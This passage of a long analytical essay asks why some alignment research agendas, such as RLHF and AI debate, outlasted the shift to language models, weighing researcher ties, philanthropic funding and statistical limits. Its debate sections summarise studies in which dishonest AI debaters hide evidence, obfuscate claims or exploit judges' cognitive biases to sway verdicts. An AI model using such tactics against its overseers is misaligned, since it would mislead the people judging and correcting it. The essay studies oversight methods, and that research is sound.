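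Without the researchers who carried it to language models, learning from human preferences might have arrived later and worked less well. Ziegler's team needed only 5,000 comparisons to teach GPT-2 a style, and labelers then preferred its continuations to those of the original model between 86 and 88 percent of the time. Summarization went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labelers liked the results no better than the article's first three sentences. One reason was that labelers and researchers disagreed about what made a good summary. When asked to choose the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, labelers agreed with researchers 46 percent of the time, while researchers agreed with one another about 60 percent of the time.

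Stiennon's team worked hard to fix this, giving labelers detailed instructions, answering their questions in a shared chat room and checking their agreement with the researchers throughout. On choices between two summaries, labelers now agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. After a correction for chance agreement, labelers' agreement with researchers had risen from about 60 percent of the researchers' agreement with each other to roughly the same level. People preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate written summaries.

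This improvement in the labeling required no new ideas. It came from a second attempt by a patient, well-funded team, most of whom had worked on the first. A method whose researchers had no money for a second attempt might have stopped at a result like Ziegler's copied sentences.

Outsiders have since adopted the method widely and changed it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford, introduced a way to train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward network or any reinforcement learning. They reported that it matched or beat standard RLHF at summarising and at answering single questions, and was much simpler to run. The paper shares no author with the 2017 paper or with OpenAI's three later ones. Because its method keeps people's comparisons but drops reinforcement learning, the two halves of RLHF may not be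 equally durable.

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced human preferences at an earlier stage of training. In its best method, the model learns to predict text together with a score for how much people would like it. This satisfied people's preferences much better than ordinary pretraining followed by feedback. The paper also shares no author with the 2017 paper, but one of its authors, Samuel Bowman, was then working partly at Anthropic, which Amodei co-founded. An investigator who excluded groups that share an employer with a carrier would have to leave this result out.

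### Debate in experiments and in theory

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, based their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Their only experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two programs argued about which digit an image showed, taking turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a weak classifier. With six pixels, the judge was right 88.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.4 percent when the pixels were chosen at random. They wanted debates in ordinary language but wrote that dialogue systems were still far from human performance.

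Other people ran the main experiments in language. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had judges answer questions about short science-fiction stories they could not read. Two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers and could show the judge short quotations. In the comparison, called consultancy, the judge talked to only one adviser, who had a 50 percent chance of having to defend the wrong answer. The 19 participants included 12 students from New York University's debate team.

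Debate gave more accurate judgements than consultancy, in sessions about two-thirds as long. In 46 percent of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation. In 52 percent of the mistaken consultancies, the adviser had hidden the relevant evidence. Greater skill would make the first kind of error rarer and the second more common, which is a reason to expect debate's advantage to grow. But when GPT-4 took the debaters' place, the researchers found no difference between debate and consultancy. They suggested that GPT-4 might not yet be good enough at arguing or deceiving, or that they had not found the right instructions for it.

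Akbir Khan and colleagues got better results from language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They used the same kind of hidden-story question, with both people and weaker language models as judges. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, which fits the errors Michael and colleagues found.

| Study | Debaters | Judges | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in the comparison |
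|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% with one adviser |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | People | 88% | 60% with no help |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | Language models | 76% | 48% with no help |

The larger gaps in Khan's study don't show that language models are better debaters than students, because a judge with no help is a much easier baseline to beat than a judge with an adviser.

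In both studies the debaters had read something that the judge had not. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, code and logic, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). With weaker language models as judges, debate beat consultancy on every task when the adviser was randomly assigned a side. Compared with having the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but the results were mixed on the other tasks. This limit is significant because a superhuman system's advantage over its supervisors would often come from its reasoning rather than from having read a document they hadn't.

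The most recent experiment is also the most critical. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models argue over which of two suspects was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgement, for example by making them longer or filling them with jargon. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Across 369 judges, the rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95 percent interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four kinds of manipulation had a statistically significant effect by itself.

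The result doesn't fully support the title. The researchers first tried each manipulated debate on six language models and kept it only if it moved at least one of them in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of selected manipulations, and average ones might have less effect. The experiment also didn't include a group of judges who heard from only one adviser. Jargon and length may mislead those judges just as much, in which case debate would still be the better choice.

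None of these four groups includes an author of the 2018 paper, so outsiders have taken up debate research, and most of them found that debate helped judges under some conditions. Three of the groups do have indirect ties to debate's inventors, though. Michael's and Khan's teams both included Bowman, which links them to Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive, and Kenton's team worked at the company where Irving had worked on debate. Only Liu and colleagues, who were all at Brown University, have no obvious tie, and they set out to find a vulnerability. Four groups are too few to show that debate helps only people close to its inventors, but there is less independent support than the number of papers suggests.

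The theory of debate has depended much more on Irving himself. The 2018 proof assumed that an honest debater could run computations whose length grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent who can use exponentially many.

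The same three researchers addressed another problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). A dishonest debater can split a false claim into so many parts that an honest opponent knows something is wrong but can't find the faulty part. In the new protocol, one system, the prover, splits up the claim, and the other, the estimator, only has to estimate each part's probability. Under certain assumptions about how sensitive the main claim is to small errors in the parts, an honest debater can win without much more computing power than the dishonest one.

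Irving has since moved to the UK's AI Security Institute. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Buhl, Irving and two others, sets out what a developer would have to establish before relying on training by debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), which Irving wrote with Jonah Brown-Cohen and four others, analyses how little of a debate the judge needs to inspect. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute, cites five works on debate that Irving has co-written since 2023. If he had left the subject in 2019, people would probably still have run experiments on debate, but much of the later theory might not exist.

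### Ideas that the same people left behind

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who invented debate, also co-wrote the 2019 paper on RLHF by Ziegler's team. That year, all three were working at the same company with the same language models. RLHF became a standard method and debate did not, so their general ability, reputation and access to models can't explain the difference.

The researchers' effort might explain why RLHF became standard. *What just happened?* complains that their engineering work soon had little connection with their proposals for overseeing stronger systems. If they had spent three years training models to debate, that method might now be standard too. But they had a reason to begin with RLHF. The debate paper says that people would have too little time to judge every debate and proposes training a model to predict their verdicts, as in the 2017 paper. Debate therefore needed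 both a learned reward and systems that could argue. RLHF needed less from a model, which fits the earlier suggestion that lasting methods require only what any capable system is likely to supply.

Leike's record offers a similar comparison. In November 2017, five months after the preference-learning paper appeared, he was the first author of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of tests for side effects and similar problems. Miljan Martic and Shane Legg also worked on both papers. Leike later led alignment work on language models at OpenAI, and he brought RLHF to that work but not gridworlds, though he had as good an opportunity as anyone to bring them. Christiano had also written several papers on agent foundations before he turned to language models, according to *What just happened?*, but that agenda did not become part of how OpenAI trained them.

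These cases count against the view that well-placed researchers can make any idea survive. They are more useful than a comparison between, say, RLHF at OpenAI and agent foundations at MIRI, where the people, the money and the models all differed. But researchers drop ideas for a reason, because they think the ideas won't work or because their employers don't want them, and it is hard to tell from outside which reason applied.

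### Why outsiders' choices are easier to study now

In 2019 there were hardly any outsiders to observe. The 2026 tracker of papers at three machine-learning conferences also checked affiliations and acknowledgements for known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found at least one behind 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 (56 percent) and 150 of the 954 from 2026 whose full text it could retrieve (16 percent). The 2019 share is very uncertain because it is based on only nine papers, but the number of papers with no such backing rose from 4 to 804.

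Suppose an idea accounts for one in twenty papers by outsiders. In 2019, there would have been an 81 percent chance that none of the four outsider papers was about it. In 2026, there would be about 40 papers on it, enough to exclude everyone who had worked with the idea's originators and still see whether the remaining researchers found it useful. For instance, the tracker lists 164 papers on scalable oversight across all years, and someone could read them to see which ones use debate, who wrote them and what they found.

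Outsiders can also do more now than they could in 2019. The code Ziegler's team released that year worked only with a 124-million-parameter model, while the team's main experiments used one with 774 million. A university group today can download far larger models and train them on preferences with the Stanford method, which needs much less computing power than full RLHF.

The tracker's figures measure independence from an idea's authors only indirectly. A paper counts as unconnected if a carrier's former students wrote it at a university that isn't on the list, and as connected if a safety funder paid for it, even if the work was done by people with no earlier connection to the idea. The project estimates that it missed about a tenth of affiliations, though correcting for that would raise the 2026 share by only about two percentage points.

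A more serious limitation is that outsiders in 2026 already know which ideas succeeded. Many of them use RLHF because the models they download were already trained with it and the software is easy to find. Their adoption of it is therefore weak evidence of its merits, whereas Böhm's team chose its method before any method was popular. The larger number of outsiders will be most useful for testing ideas that are not yet standard, such as debate, and for studying the next change of architecture, if investigators record who has adopted what before that change happens.

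### What happens to a field when its star dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, 2019) studies 452 eminent life scientists who died while they were still active. It compares the subfields they had worked in with similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive. This is much closer to a real natural experiment than the LLM shift, because there were hundreds of events and the timing of a death has little to do with the quality of the scientist's ideas, whereas researchers usually choose when to leave an idea.

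After a star scientist's death, former collaborators published much less in the subfield. Scientists who had never collaborated with the star published about 8 percent more on average, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. These newcomers mostly came from other fields and drew on different earlier research.

The subfields survived the loss of their stars in the sense that people still study the same problems. The stars' approaches fared less well, since the people who knew them best published less and the newcomers built on other work. A count of papers on AI oversight could likewise hide the replacement of one approach by another.

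Azoulay and colleagues also concluded that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge leading scientists who were still alive, and stayed away more when those scientists' collaborators controlled journals or grant money. An alignment idea that only its authors adopt may therefore be weak, or its authors may dominate the topic so much that others work elsewhere. Applying the 8 percent figure to alignment research would be risky, because in 2019 the field was too small and too new to have many outsiders waiting to enter.

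The nearest equivalents in alignment are cases where researchers left a company. By the time the InstructGPT paper appeared in 2022, Christiano had left OpenAI for the Alignment Research Center, and Amodei and Brown had left to found Anthropic. OpenAI kept using RLHF without them. DeepMind researchers likewise published their 2024 experiments on debate without Irving. Work on both ideas could evidently continue at a company after particular people left. But those people took their ideas with them, and neither company lost everyone who carried the idea, since Leike had joined OpenAI in the meantime and Brown-Cohen was on the DeepMind paper.

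### Able people also choose their ideas

Someone who believes that RLHF lasted on its merits can object that good researchers look for promising ideas, so it is no accident which ideas they carry. If Christiano and Amodei worked on learning from preferences because they could see that it would scale, then the idea's merits helped it survive partly by attracting them. Comparing only ideas with equally able carriers would then hide some of the effect that the investigator wants to measure.

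Looking at when people joined helps somewhat with this. The InstructGPT paper has 20 authors, 15 of whom had not been on any of the three earlier papers in the table and text above. They joined a line of work that already had good results, so the idea's success probably helped to attract them, or at least led OpenAI to assign them to it. It would therefore be wrong to count their talent as an independent advantage for RLHF. Christiano, Leike and Amodei chose the idea before anyone had shown that it worked with large neural networks, so more of their contribution could be luck for RLHF, though they did have Akrour's results to go on.

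The same reasoning applies to departures. Christiano and Amodei understood debate as well as anyone, and when they put their time into RLHF and left debate largely to Irving, they had judged that RLHF was a better use of the next few years. An investigator who attributed debate's slow progress to a shortage of researchers would be ignoring that judgment. However, the judgment dates from 2019, and Khan's results suggest that language models have since become much better at arguing.

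## Separating merit from funding and fashion

During the LLM shift, a handful of organisations paid for much of alignment research, and their choices affected which agendas could hire. An investigator studying whether a trait helped research last therefore has to decide how to account for funding. Comparing only agendas with similar budgets can give the wrong answer, even though it seems cautious.

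### Three places for money in the comparison

In these diagrams an arrow means "affects":

- Confounder: trait ← fashion → funding → survival
- Mediator: trait → useful results → funding → survival
- Part of the measure: trait → useful results → funding, where having funding is what counts as survival

Around 2017, for example, enthusiasm for deep learning could have led researchers to choose methods that suited neural networks and, separately, led funders to pay for such methods. Fashion would then be the confounder, affecting survival through funding. Alternatively, the trait could have made research more useful, and funders could have noticed.

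In a hypothetical set of 100 projects, 50 have a certain trait and 50 don't. Well-funded projects last 80 percent of the time and poorly funded ones 20 percent, whether or not they have the trait. Forty of the projects with the trait are well funded, but only ten of those without it are.

| | Lasted, with the trait | Lasted, without the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Well funded | 32 of 40 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
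| Poorly funded | 2 of 10 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| All projects | 34 of 50 (68%) | 16 of 50 (32%) |

Overall, projects with the trait are 36 percentage points more likely to last. Among projects with similar funding, the gap is zero.

If fashion produced the difference in funding, the estimate of zero is right, because giving the trait to another project would not have brought it any money. But the table would look the same if the trait had made projects useful and funders had rewarded them for it. In that case, giving a project the trait would raise its chance of good funding from 20 to 80 percent and its chance of lasting from 32 to 68 percent. Adjusting for funding would hide this entire 36-point effect.

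Real differences in funding probably have both causes. If m is the share of the difference that the trait itself caused, the trait's effect in this example is

m × (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.36m

The first bracket is the gap in funding between projects with and without the trait, and the second is the amount by which good funding raises a project's chance of lasting. When m is one half, the effect is 18 points. An investigator therefore needs to know how funders chose projects and how much their money mattered.

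Adjusting for funding can even make a helpful trait look harmful. If funders support projects that are either useful or run by well-connected people, the well-funded projects without the trait will tend to have better connections and may last longer because of them.

A measure of survival that counts staff, organisations or grants is partly a measure of funding. Counting full-time researchers is nearly the same as counting salaries, so using that count as evidence that funding helps research last would be circular.

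### One large funder with few people to judge technical work

In the 2026 tracker of papers at three machine-learning conferences, 120 safety papers credit Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. The next most credited philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, was credited in 10.

Those 120 papers are only about 5 percent of the tracker's safety papers, though, and roughly three-quarters have no verified link to any safety organisation or funder on its list. Companies probably matter more than philanthropy here, because they pay their own researchers' salaries. Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 of the papers and OpenAI staff on 74.

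Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. The amounts in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $570 million for 2025, of which Coefficient Giving gave $409 million, or 72 percent. The bulletin's forecasts for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, with Coefficient Giving's share down to 54 percent. Many of these figures are best guesses, some money is counted twice, and the totals include funding for policy work.

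It is harder to tell how the money is divided among research topics. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* counts $28 million in technical grants from Open Philanthropy in 2024 and classifies 68 percent of it as funding for evaluations and benchmarking, which means testing what models can do and how they behave. The analyst spent a few hours sorting the non-policy grants in the public database by topic, mostly by name alone. The analyst admits there are errors, and a grant name such as "general support" would reveal nothing about the research.

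Most of the evaluation grants came from one call for proposals on language-model benchmarks, so the 68 percent may partly reflect the timing of that call. The total used for that percentage is also far below the funder's own figure. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million for 2024, but that covers security and fieldbuilding as well as technical safety. The roughly $19 million for evaluations would be 11 percent of that larger amount.

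The funder's calls for proposals are a better guide to what it wanted. In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for alignment projects that used deep learning, and said it was focusing on scenarios where advanced AI consists of large neural networks. The four directions it named were measuring risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and truthful and honest AI. Applicants could request up to $1 million over two years, and Open Philanthropy offered to pay for access to OpenAI's larger language models. Work on agent foundations did not obviously fit the call.

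Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, reports $16.6 million in resulting grants in *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. It lists 24 recipients, including eight for truthful and honest AI, seven for human feedback and six for interpretability. One of the eight recipients for truthful and honest AI was Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016.

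Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million across 21 areas, most of them about language models. Theory was eligible, including work on why trained models generalise as they do. But Open Philanthropy set a high bar for more transparent architectures, conceptual work on risk, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. It also acknowledged that the list was biased towards subjects its evaluators knew, which is fairly direct evidence that familiarity, as well as merit, influenced the funding.

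Few people made these judgements. One programme officer started making grants in November 2022 and was, for much of the following year, the only person at Open Philanthropy working mainly on technical research grants. The officer put off open calls because nobody was available to read the applications. Peter Favaloro, who later built a second team there, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back funding. He added that when Open Philanthropy looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

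More money has not removed the shortage of grantmakers, which can delay funding for reasons that have little to do with merit. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post, a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. In response, a commenter who sometimes recommends grants for another fund named five organisations that could each absorb another $10 million. The post's writer replied that good organisations can have funding gaps for several reasons, including that nobody has had time to review them.

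The same post describes a shift towards projects the funder designs itself. Staff identify a gap, then recruit someone to found an organisation that will fill it. The organisation has no results when it receives the grant, so an investigator couldn't treat the grant as a reward for good results.

### What happened to MIRI's money

MIRI's grants from Open Philanthropy show how one funder treated agent foundations over several years.

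| Year | Amount | Period | Stated basis for the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | | Saw value in MIRI, but was unconvinced by its research approach |
| 2017 | $3.75 million | Three years | A very positive outside review of one result |
| 2019 | $2.65 million | Two years | Much the same arguments as before |
| 2020 | $7.70 million | Two years | The combined judgements of a committee |

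Open Philanthropy increased its funding for MIRI in 2017 at least partly in response to evidence. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explains that an outstanding machine-learning researcher had praised MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Open Philanthropy's advisers were still sceptical on balance. By then, Open Philanthropy had also made other grants in the field, and worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement.

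New results can't so easily explain the increase in 2020. Open Philanthropy had written in 2019 that its view of the basic pros and cons hadn't changed, and Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* repeats this. Yet the 2020 grant was worth almost three times as much per year as the 2019 grant. The committee members may have known about unpublished work, since MIRI kept most of its research private by then.

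For at least one team, MIRI's agent foundations group, the shortage of money came after the decision to stop. MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy's money to cover about 60 percent of its budget for the next two years. MIRI (2024) recalls that it needed no fundraiser after 2019, partly because of large donations in 2020 and 2021 and partly because it had scaled down its alignment work while reconsidering its strategy. It closed the agent foundations team in 2024. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found other funding.

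*Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Good Ventures, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Together with the fundraiser's proceeds, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. By 2024, however, MIRI had closed its agent foundations team and was expanding its communications and governance teams. Measuring survival by grants to MIRI would therefore make agent foundations look like a success.

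None of this proves that agent foundations failed on its merits. An institute could also turn from research to policy because it expects there to be too little time for the research to produce results.

### New money for theory in 2026

Theory has since attracted much larger sums. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million, about eleven times the total of the four grants to MIRI, for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million as the base and $52 million as conditional on hiring and computing needs. Resolution plans both theory and rigorous experiments, with AI systems doing part of the work. Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, and did so 12 days after the first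 conversation.

Resolution argues that now is the time to expand because leading AI systems can finally make real progress on theory. If this is what persuaded Coefficient Giving, language models helped this research get funded, and the research's independence from any particular architecture may have had little to do with the decision.

Other funders had already started to support alignment research outside the main philanthropic channel. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. The project's total funding had reached £27 million when AISI announced the first 60 grants. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI commits $7.5 million to the project and mentions conceptual approaches among the work it wants to support.

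The clearest examples of funders going against fashion are much smaller. The Corrigibility Research Fund pays for work on getting AI systems to accept correction, a subject MIRI had studied. The fund's first round gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, according to Manifund. ILIAD, which Manifund also lists as a funder, supports foundational alignment research, including work by people outside universities, but doesn't publish the size of its grants.

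### Practical use or evidence of merit

A machine-learning professor who worked on alignment before the shift has argued that most AI researchers took up alignment for practical reasons. Around 2020, only specialists could reliably draw out the abilities of models like GPT-3. Alignment methods helped with this, so a problem most of the field had dismissed became a normal research topic. The professor recalls students who wanted to work on alignment but whose supervisors called it a waste of time. The professor also thinks the popular methods did little to make AI trustworthy.

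On this account, alignment research attracted people and money because it improved products. Usefulness in products counts as merit if survival means adoption by companies, but it is a confounder, much like fashion, if survival means that the research reduced risk.

Funders can reply that they followed evidence. The 2017 grant to MIRI came after a favorable expert review. OpenAI's researchers showed in 2019 and 2020 that human feedback worked on text, and Open Philanthropy asked for more research on it in 2021. Favaloro's difficulty in finding excellent projects also suggests that a lack of money was not the only thing holding some research back.

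The totals favor the professor's explanation for the growth of the field:

| Year | Safety papers at three conferences | Open Philanthropy's technical grants, excluding evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 48 | $62.1 million |
| 2023 | 101 | $43.4 million |
| 2024 | 370 | $10.8 million (projected) |

Papers increased nearly eightfold while the grants fell by 83 percent. Research paid for in 2022 was probably still appearing in 2024, and the grant figures come from the same rough classification as the 68 percent. Still, Open Philanthropy is very unlikely to have been the main cause of this growth, because so few of the papers credit it. The same conferences accepted only 26 safety papers in 2020 and 31 in 2021, and the steepest rise came after ChatGPT. That timing fits an explanation based on practical use but is later than the professor's account suggests.

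Estimates of the workforce also suggest that the growth came from outside the established organisations. One compiler estimated that the number of full-time technical researchers rose from about 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, and non-technical staff from 100 to 500. Over the same period, safety papers at the three conferences increased from 48 to 744. Unless researchers became much more productive, most of the additional papers must have come from people the compiler didn't count.

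The estimate could well be too low, because it covers only organisations that the compiler found with web searches and an AI research tool. One academic objected that it misses people who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation, and said that it counts 10 researchers at the academic's own centre when 18 would be more accurate.

Evidence of merit explains some grants, such as MIRI's in 2017, better than it explains the growth of the whole field. Philanthropic funding also matters more to a small agenda that depends on one donor than to interpretability or RLHF, which companies fund.

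### Tests of what the money did

Several tests could help estimate the two quantities in the earlier formula.

| Test | What it helps to estimate | Carried out so far |
|---|---|---|
| See whether money or results came first | How funders chose | Informally, for a few agendas |
| Look for well-funded work that faded | How much money mattered | Individual cases, such as MIRI |
| Look for poorly funded work that lasted | How much money mattered | Individual cases |
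| Follow projects that lost FTX money | How much money mattered | No published comparison |
| Compare similar applicants with and without grants | How much money mattered | No published comparison |

Whether funding came before or after results is weak evidence of whether a research direction succeeded on merit. For RLHF on language models, Open Philanthropy's call for proposals followed the first results, but its 2017 grant to OpenAI came before them. A good funder often has to pay before there are any results. Resolution has received $160 million, but most of the theory it will pay for doesn't exist yet. If developers are using that theory by 2030, the order of events won't show whether Coefficient Giving recognised a good idea or gave an ordinary one enough resources to succeed.

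MIRI's case shows that money is not enough to make research last, but one case is weak evidence of how much money helps. Even in the invented example, a fifth of the well-funded projects faded.

Agent foundations research may also have lasted with little money. The 2025 workforce estimate lists only eight full-time people at active agent-foundations groups, yet conference output was slightly higher that year than in 2020. Poorly funded ideas that disappeared are harder to find than those that lasted.

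The collapse of FTX comes closest to a natural experiment. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders financed a large charitable fund that supported AI safety among other causes. The exchange went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research the fund supported. An investigator could list the projects that relied on the fund's money, match them with projects in the same agenda that had other funders, and see which were still active two years later.

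Matching within an agenda matters because OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after the FTX bankruptcy. A simple comparison of 2022 with 2023 would mix the effect of lost funding with that of the largest increase in public interest the field had ever had.

Replacement grants also complicate the comparison. Open Philanthropy's new programme officer spent the first few months evaluating affected applicants, mostly academics. If 70 percent of the matched projects and 55 percent of the FTX projects lasted, but half of the FTX projects found new money, the 15-point gap would come entirely from the other half. The effect of going without money would then be about 30 points. This assumes that a replacement grant fully made up for the loss and that FTX's projects were otherwise as likely to last as their matches. The second assumption could easily fail if FTX had backed newer or riskier projects.

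Even a perfect FTX study would estimate only the effect of money on survival. It wouldn't show whether funders had chosen projects for their merit.

Grant applications allow a cleaner comparison, between funded and unfunded projects that reviewers endorsed. Manifund reports that in a 2026 round, grantmaking.ai, an initiative it hosts, received 581 applications for $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and 33 projects received money. If all 33 were among the 91, 58 endorsed projects got no grant in that round. A researcher could record which projects found money elsewhere, then check in 2028 which of the 91 were still active. With groups this small, survival rates would have to differ by more than about 20 percentage points to stand out from chance.

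## Drawing inferences from a single transition

Better records of staff and funding would make the comparison between agendas fairer, but every agenda would still have gone through the same change of architecture. The peculiarities of the LLM shift, above all that the new systems read and write text, affected all the agendas at once. An investigator who lists twelve agendas and finds that six lasted would therefore be wrong to count them as twelve independent trials of what makes research last.

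### Twelve agendas that went through one event

Medical researchers have the same problem when they study patients who share a doctor. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, studied patients from 73 practices in and around Vermont. If patients at the same practice are no more alike than patients at different ones, each patient adds a full unit of information. If they are identical, there is no point in measuring more than one of them. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures where a case falls between these extremes:

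ρ = variation between practices / (variation between practices + variation within them)

Across 112 characteristics, from blood pressure to income, the median ρ was only 0.0185. The highest, 0.288, was for whether a patient's yearly kidney test was up to date, presumably because some practices order the test more reliably than others.

The effective number of independent cases comes from the same formula as for the thirty methods on the 2016 list. For n cases in a single group, it is:

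n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The denominator is the design effect, the factor by which a clustered trial often has to enlarge its sample, according to *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes*, a study of a different group of patients. For 120 patients at one Vermont practice, roughly the average number, the formula gives the equivalent of about 37 independent patients at the median correlation and 3.4 at the correlation for the kidney test.

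For alignment research, the shift takes the place of the practice and the agendas take the place of the patients. With twelve agendas and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 12 / (1 + 11 × 0.5), or about 1.8. A longer list of agendas would barely help:

| Assumed ρ | Effective number from 12 agendas | Effective number from 100 agendas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 9.2 |
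| 0.25 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The calculation assumes that every pair of agendas is equally correlated, which is unlikely because RLHF has much more in common with recursive reward modelling than with agent foundations. The value of 0.5 is also a guess. Estimating ρ would require measuring how much survival rates vary from one shift to another, which is impossible with a single shift.

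The figure of 1.8 applies to how often alignment research lasts through a shift, but not directly to whether agendas with a certain trait did better than the others in this shift. Even if the LLM shift was unusually harsh and cut every agenda's chance of lasting by 30 percentage points, the gap between the two groups would be unchanged. All twelve agendas can therefore contribute to that comparison, although shared staff and funding still reduce how much evidence they provide.

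People who cite the LLM shift want to know whether the trait will help next time, and its benefit may differ between shifts. A method that needs only outputs people can compare did well when the new systems wrote answers in plain English. It might do worse if the next systems mainly design proteins, say, and few people can tell a good design from a bad one. Even an accurate measurement of the trait's benefit in the LLM shift would therefore give only one observation for claims about future shifts, whatever value of ρ someone assumes. A low ρ would mean that shifts hardly differ in their effects on survival, but only another shift could show that ρ is low.

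Statisticians object to clinical trials with a similar flaw. *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design* (Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues, 2023) criticises a Thai trial of a treatment for older adults with depression. The trial had many participants but only two groups, one treated and one untreated. Nobody could separate the effect of the treatment from other differences between the two groups, and the trial had zero degrees of freedom for testing the difference. The shift to LLMs likewise gives no way to separate the effects of a change of architecture in general from those of a change to text.

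### What one success is worth

Another calculation shows how little one success establishes about a single agenda. Let p be the agenda's unknown probability of lasting through a shift. Someone with no idea what p is might start by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The agenda then lasts through one shift. High values of p made that outcome more likely than low ones did, so each value now gets weight in proportion to p:

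density of p after one success = 2p

The agenda's chance of lasting through the next shift is the average of p under these weights:

∫₀¹ p × 2p dp = 2/3

The probability that p is below x is x². Leaving out 2.5 percent at each end gives an interval from √0.025 to √0.975, or about 0.16 to 0.99. The table shows how the estimate would change with a longer record.

| Shifts survived, with no failures | Average chance of surviving the next | 95 percent interval for p |
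|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.16 to 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.29 to 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.54 to 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.72 to 1.00 |

For an agenda that faded, the same method gives an average chance of one third and an interval of 0.01 to 0.84, which overlaps heavily with the interval for an agenda that lasted. One shift is somewhat better evidence of which of two agendas is more robust than of how robust either is. If one lasted and the other faded, and their values of p are unrelated, the one that lasted has a five-in-six chance of having the higher p. So a person can reasonably believe that RLHF is more robust than side-effect penalties while having very little idea how robust either is.

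With so little data, the result depends heavily on the uniform prior. A sceptic who started with a prior mean of one quarter, as if the agenda had already failed twice, would finish at two fifths instead of two thirds.

The calculation also assumes that p is the same for every shift. The LLM shift left most of the machine-learning assumptions of 2018 in place, so an agenda's chance of surviving a larger change is probably lower.

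Another assumption, which is wrong for RLHF, is that the agenda's proponents did nothing to bring about a shift that suited them. The earlier guess was that RLHF's developers had a 10 to 50 percent chance of steering companies towards an architecture that suited it. At 10 percent, the average falls from 0.67 to 0.64. At 50 percent, it falls to 0.56, only slightly above the one half that the person started with.

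Finally, the result depends on what counts as survival. Debate's average chance of surviving the next shift is two thirds if survival means that people still use its concepts, and one third if it means that developers routinely train models with debate.

### Where a second case might come from

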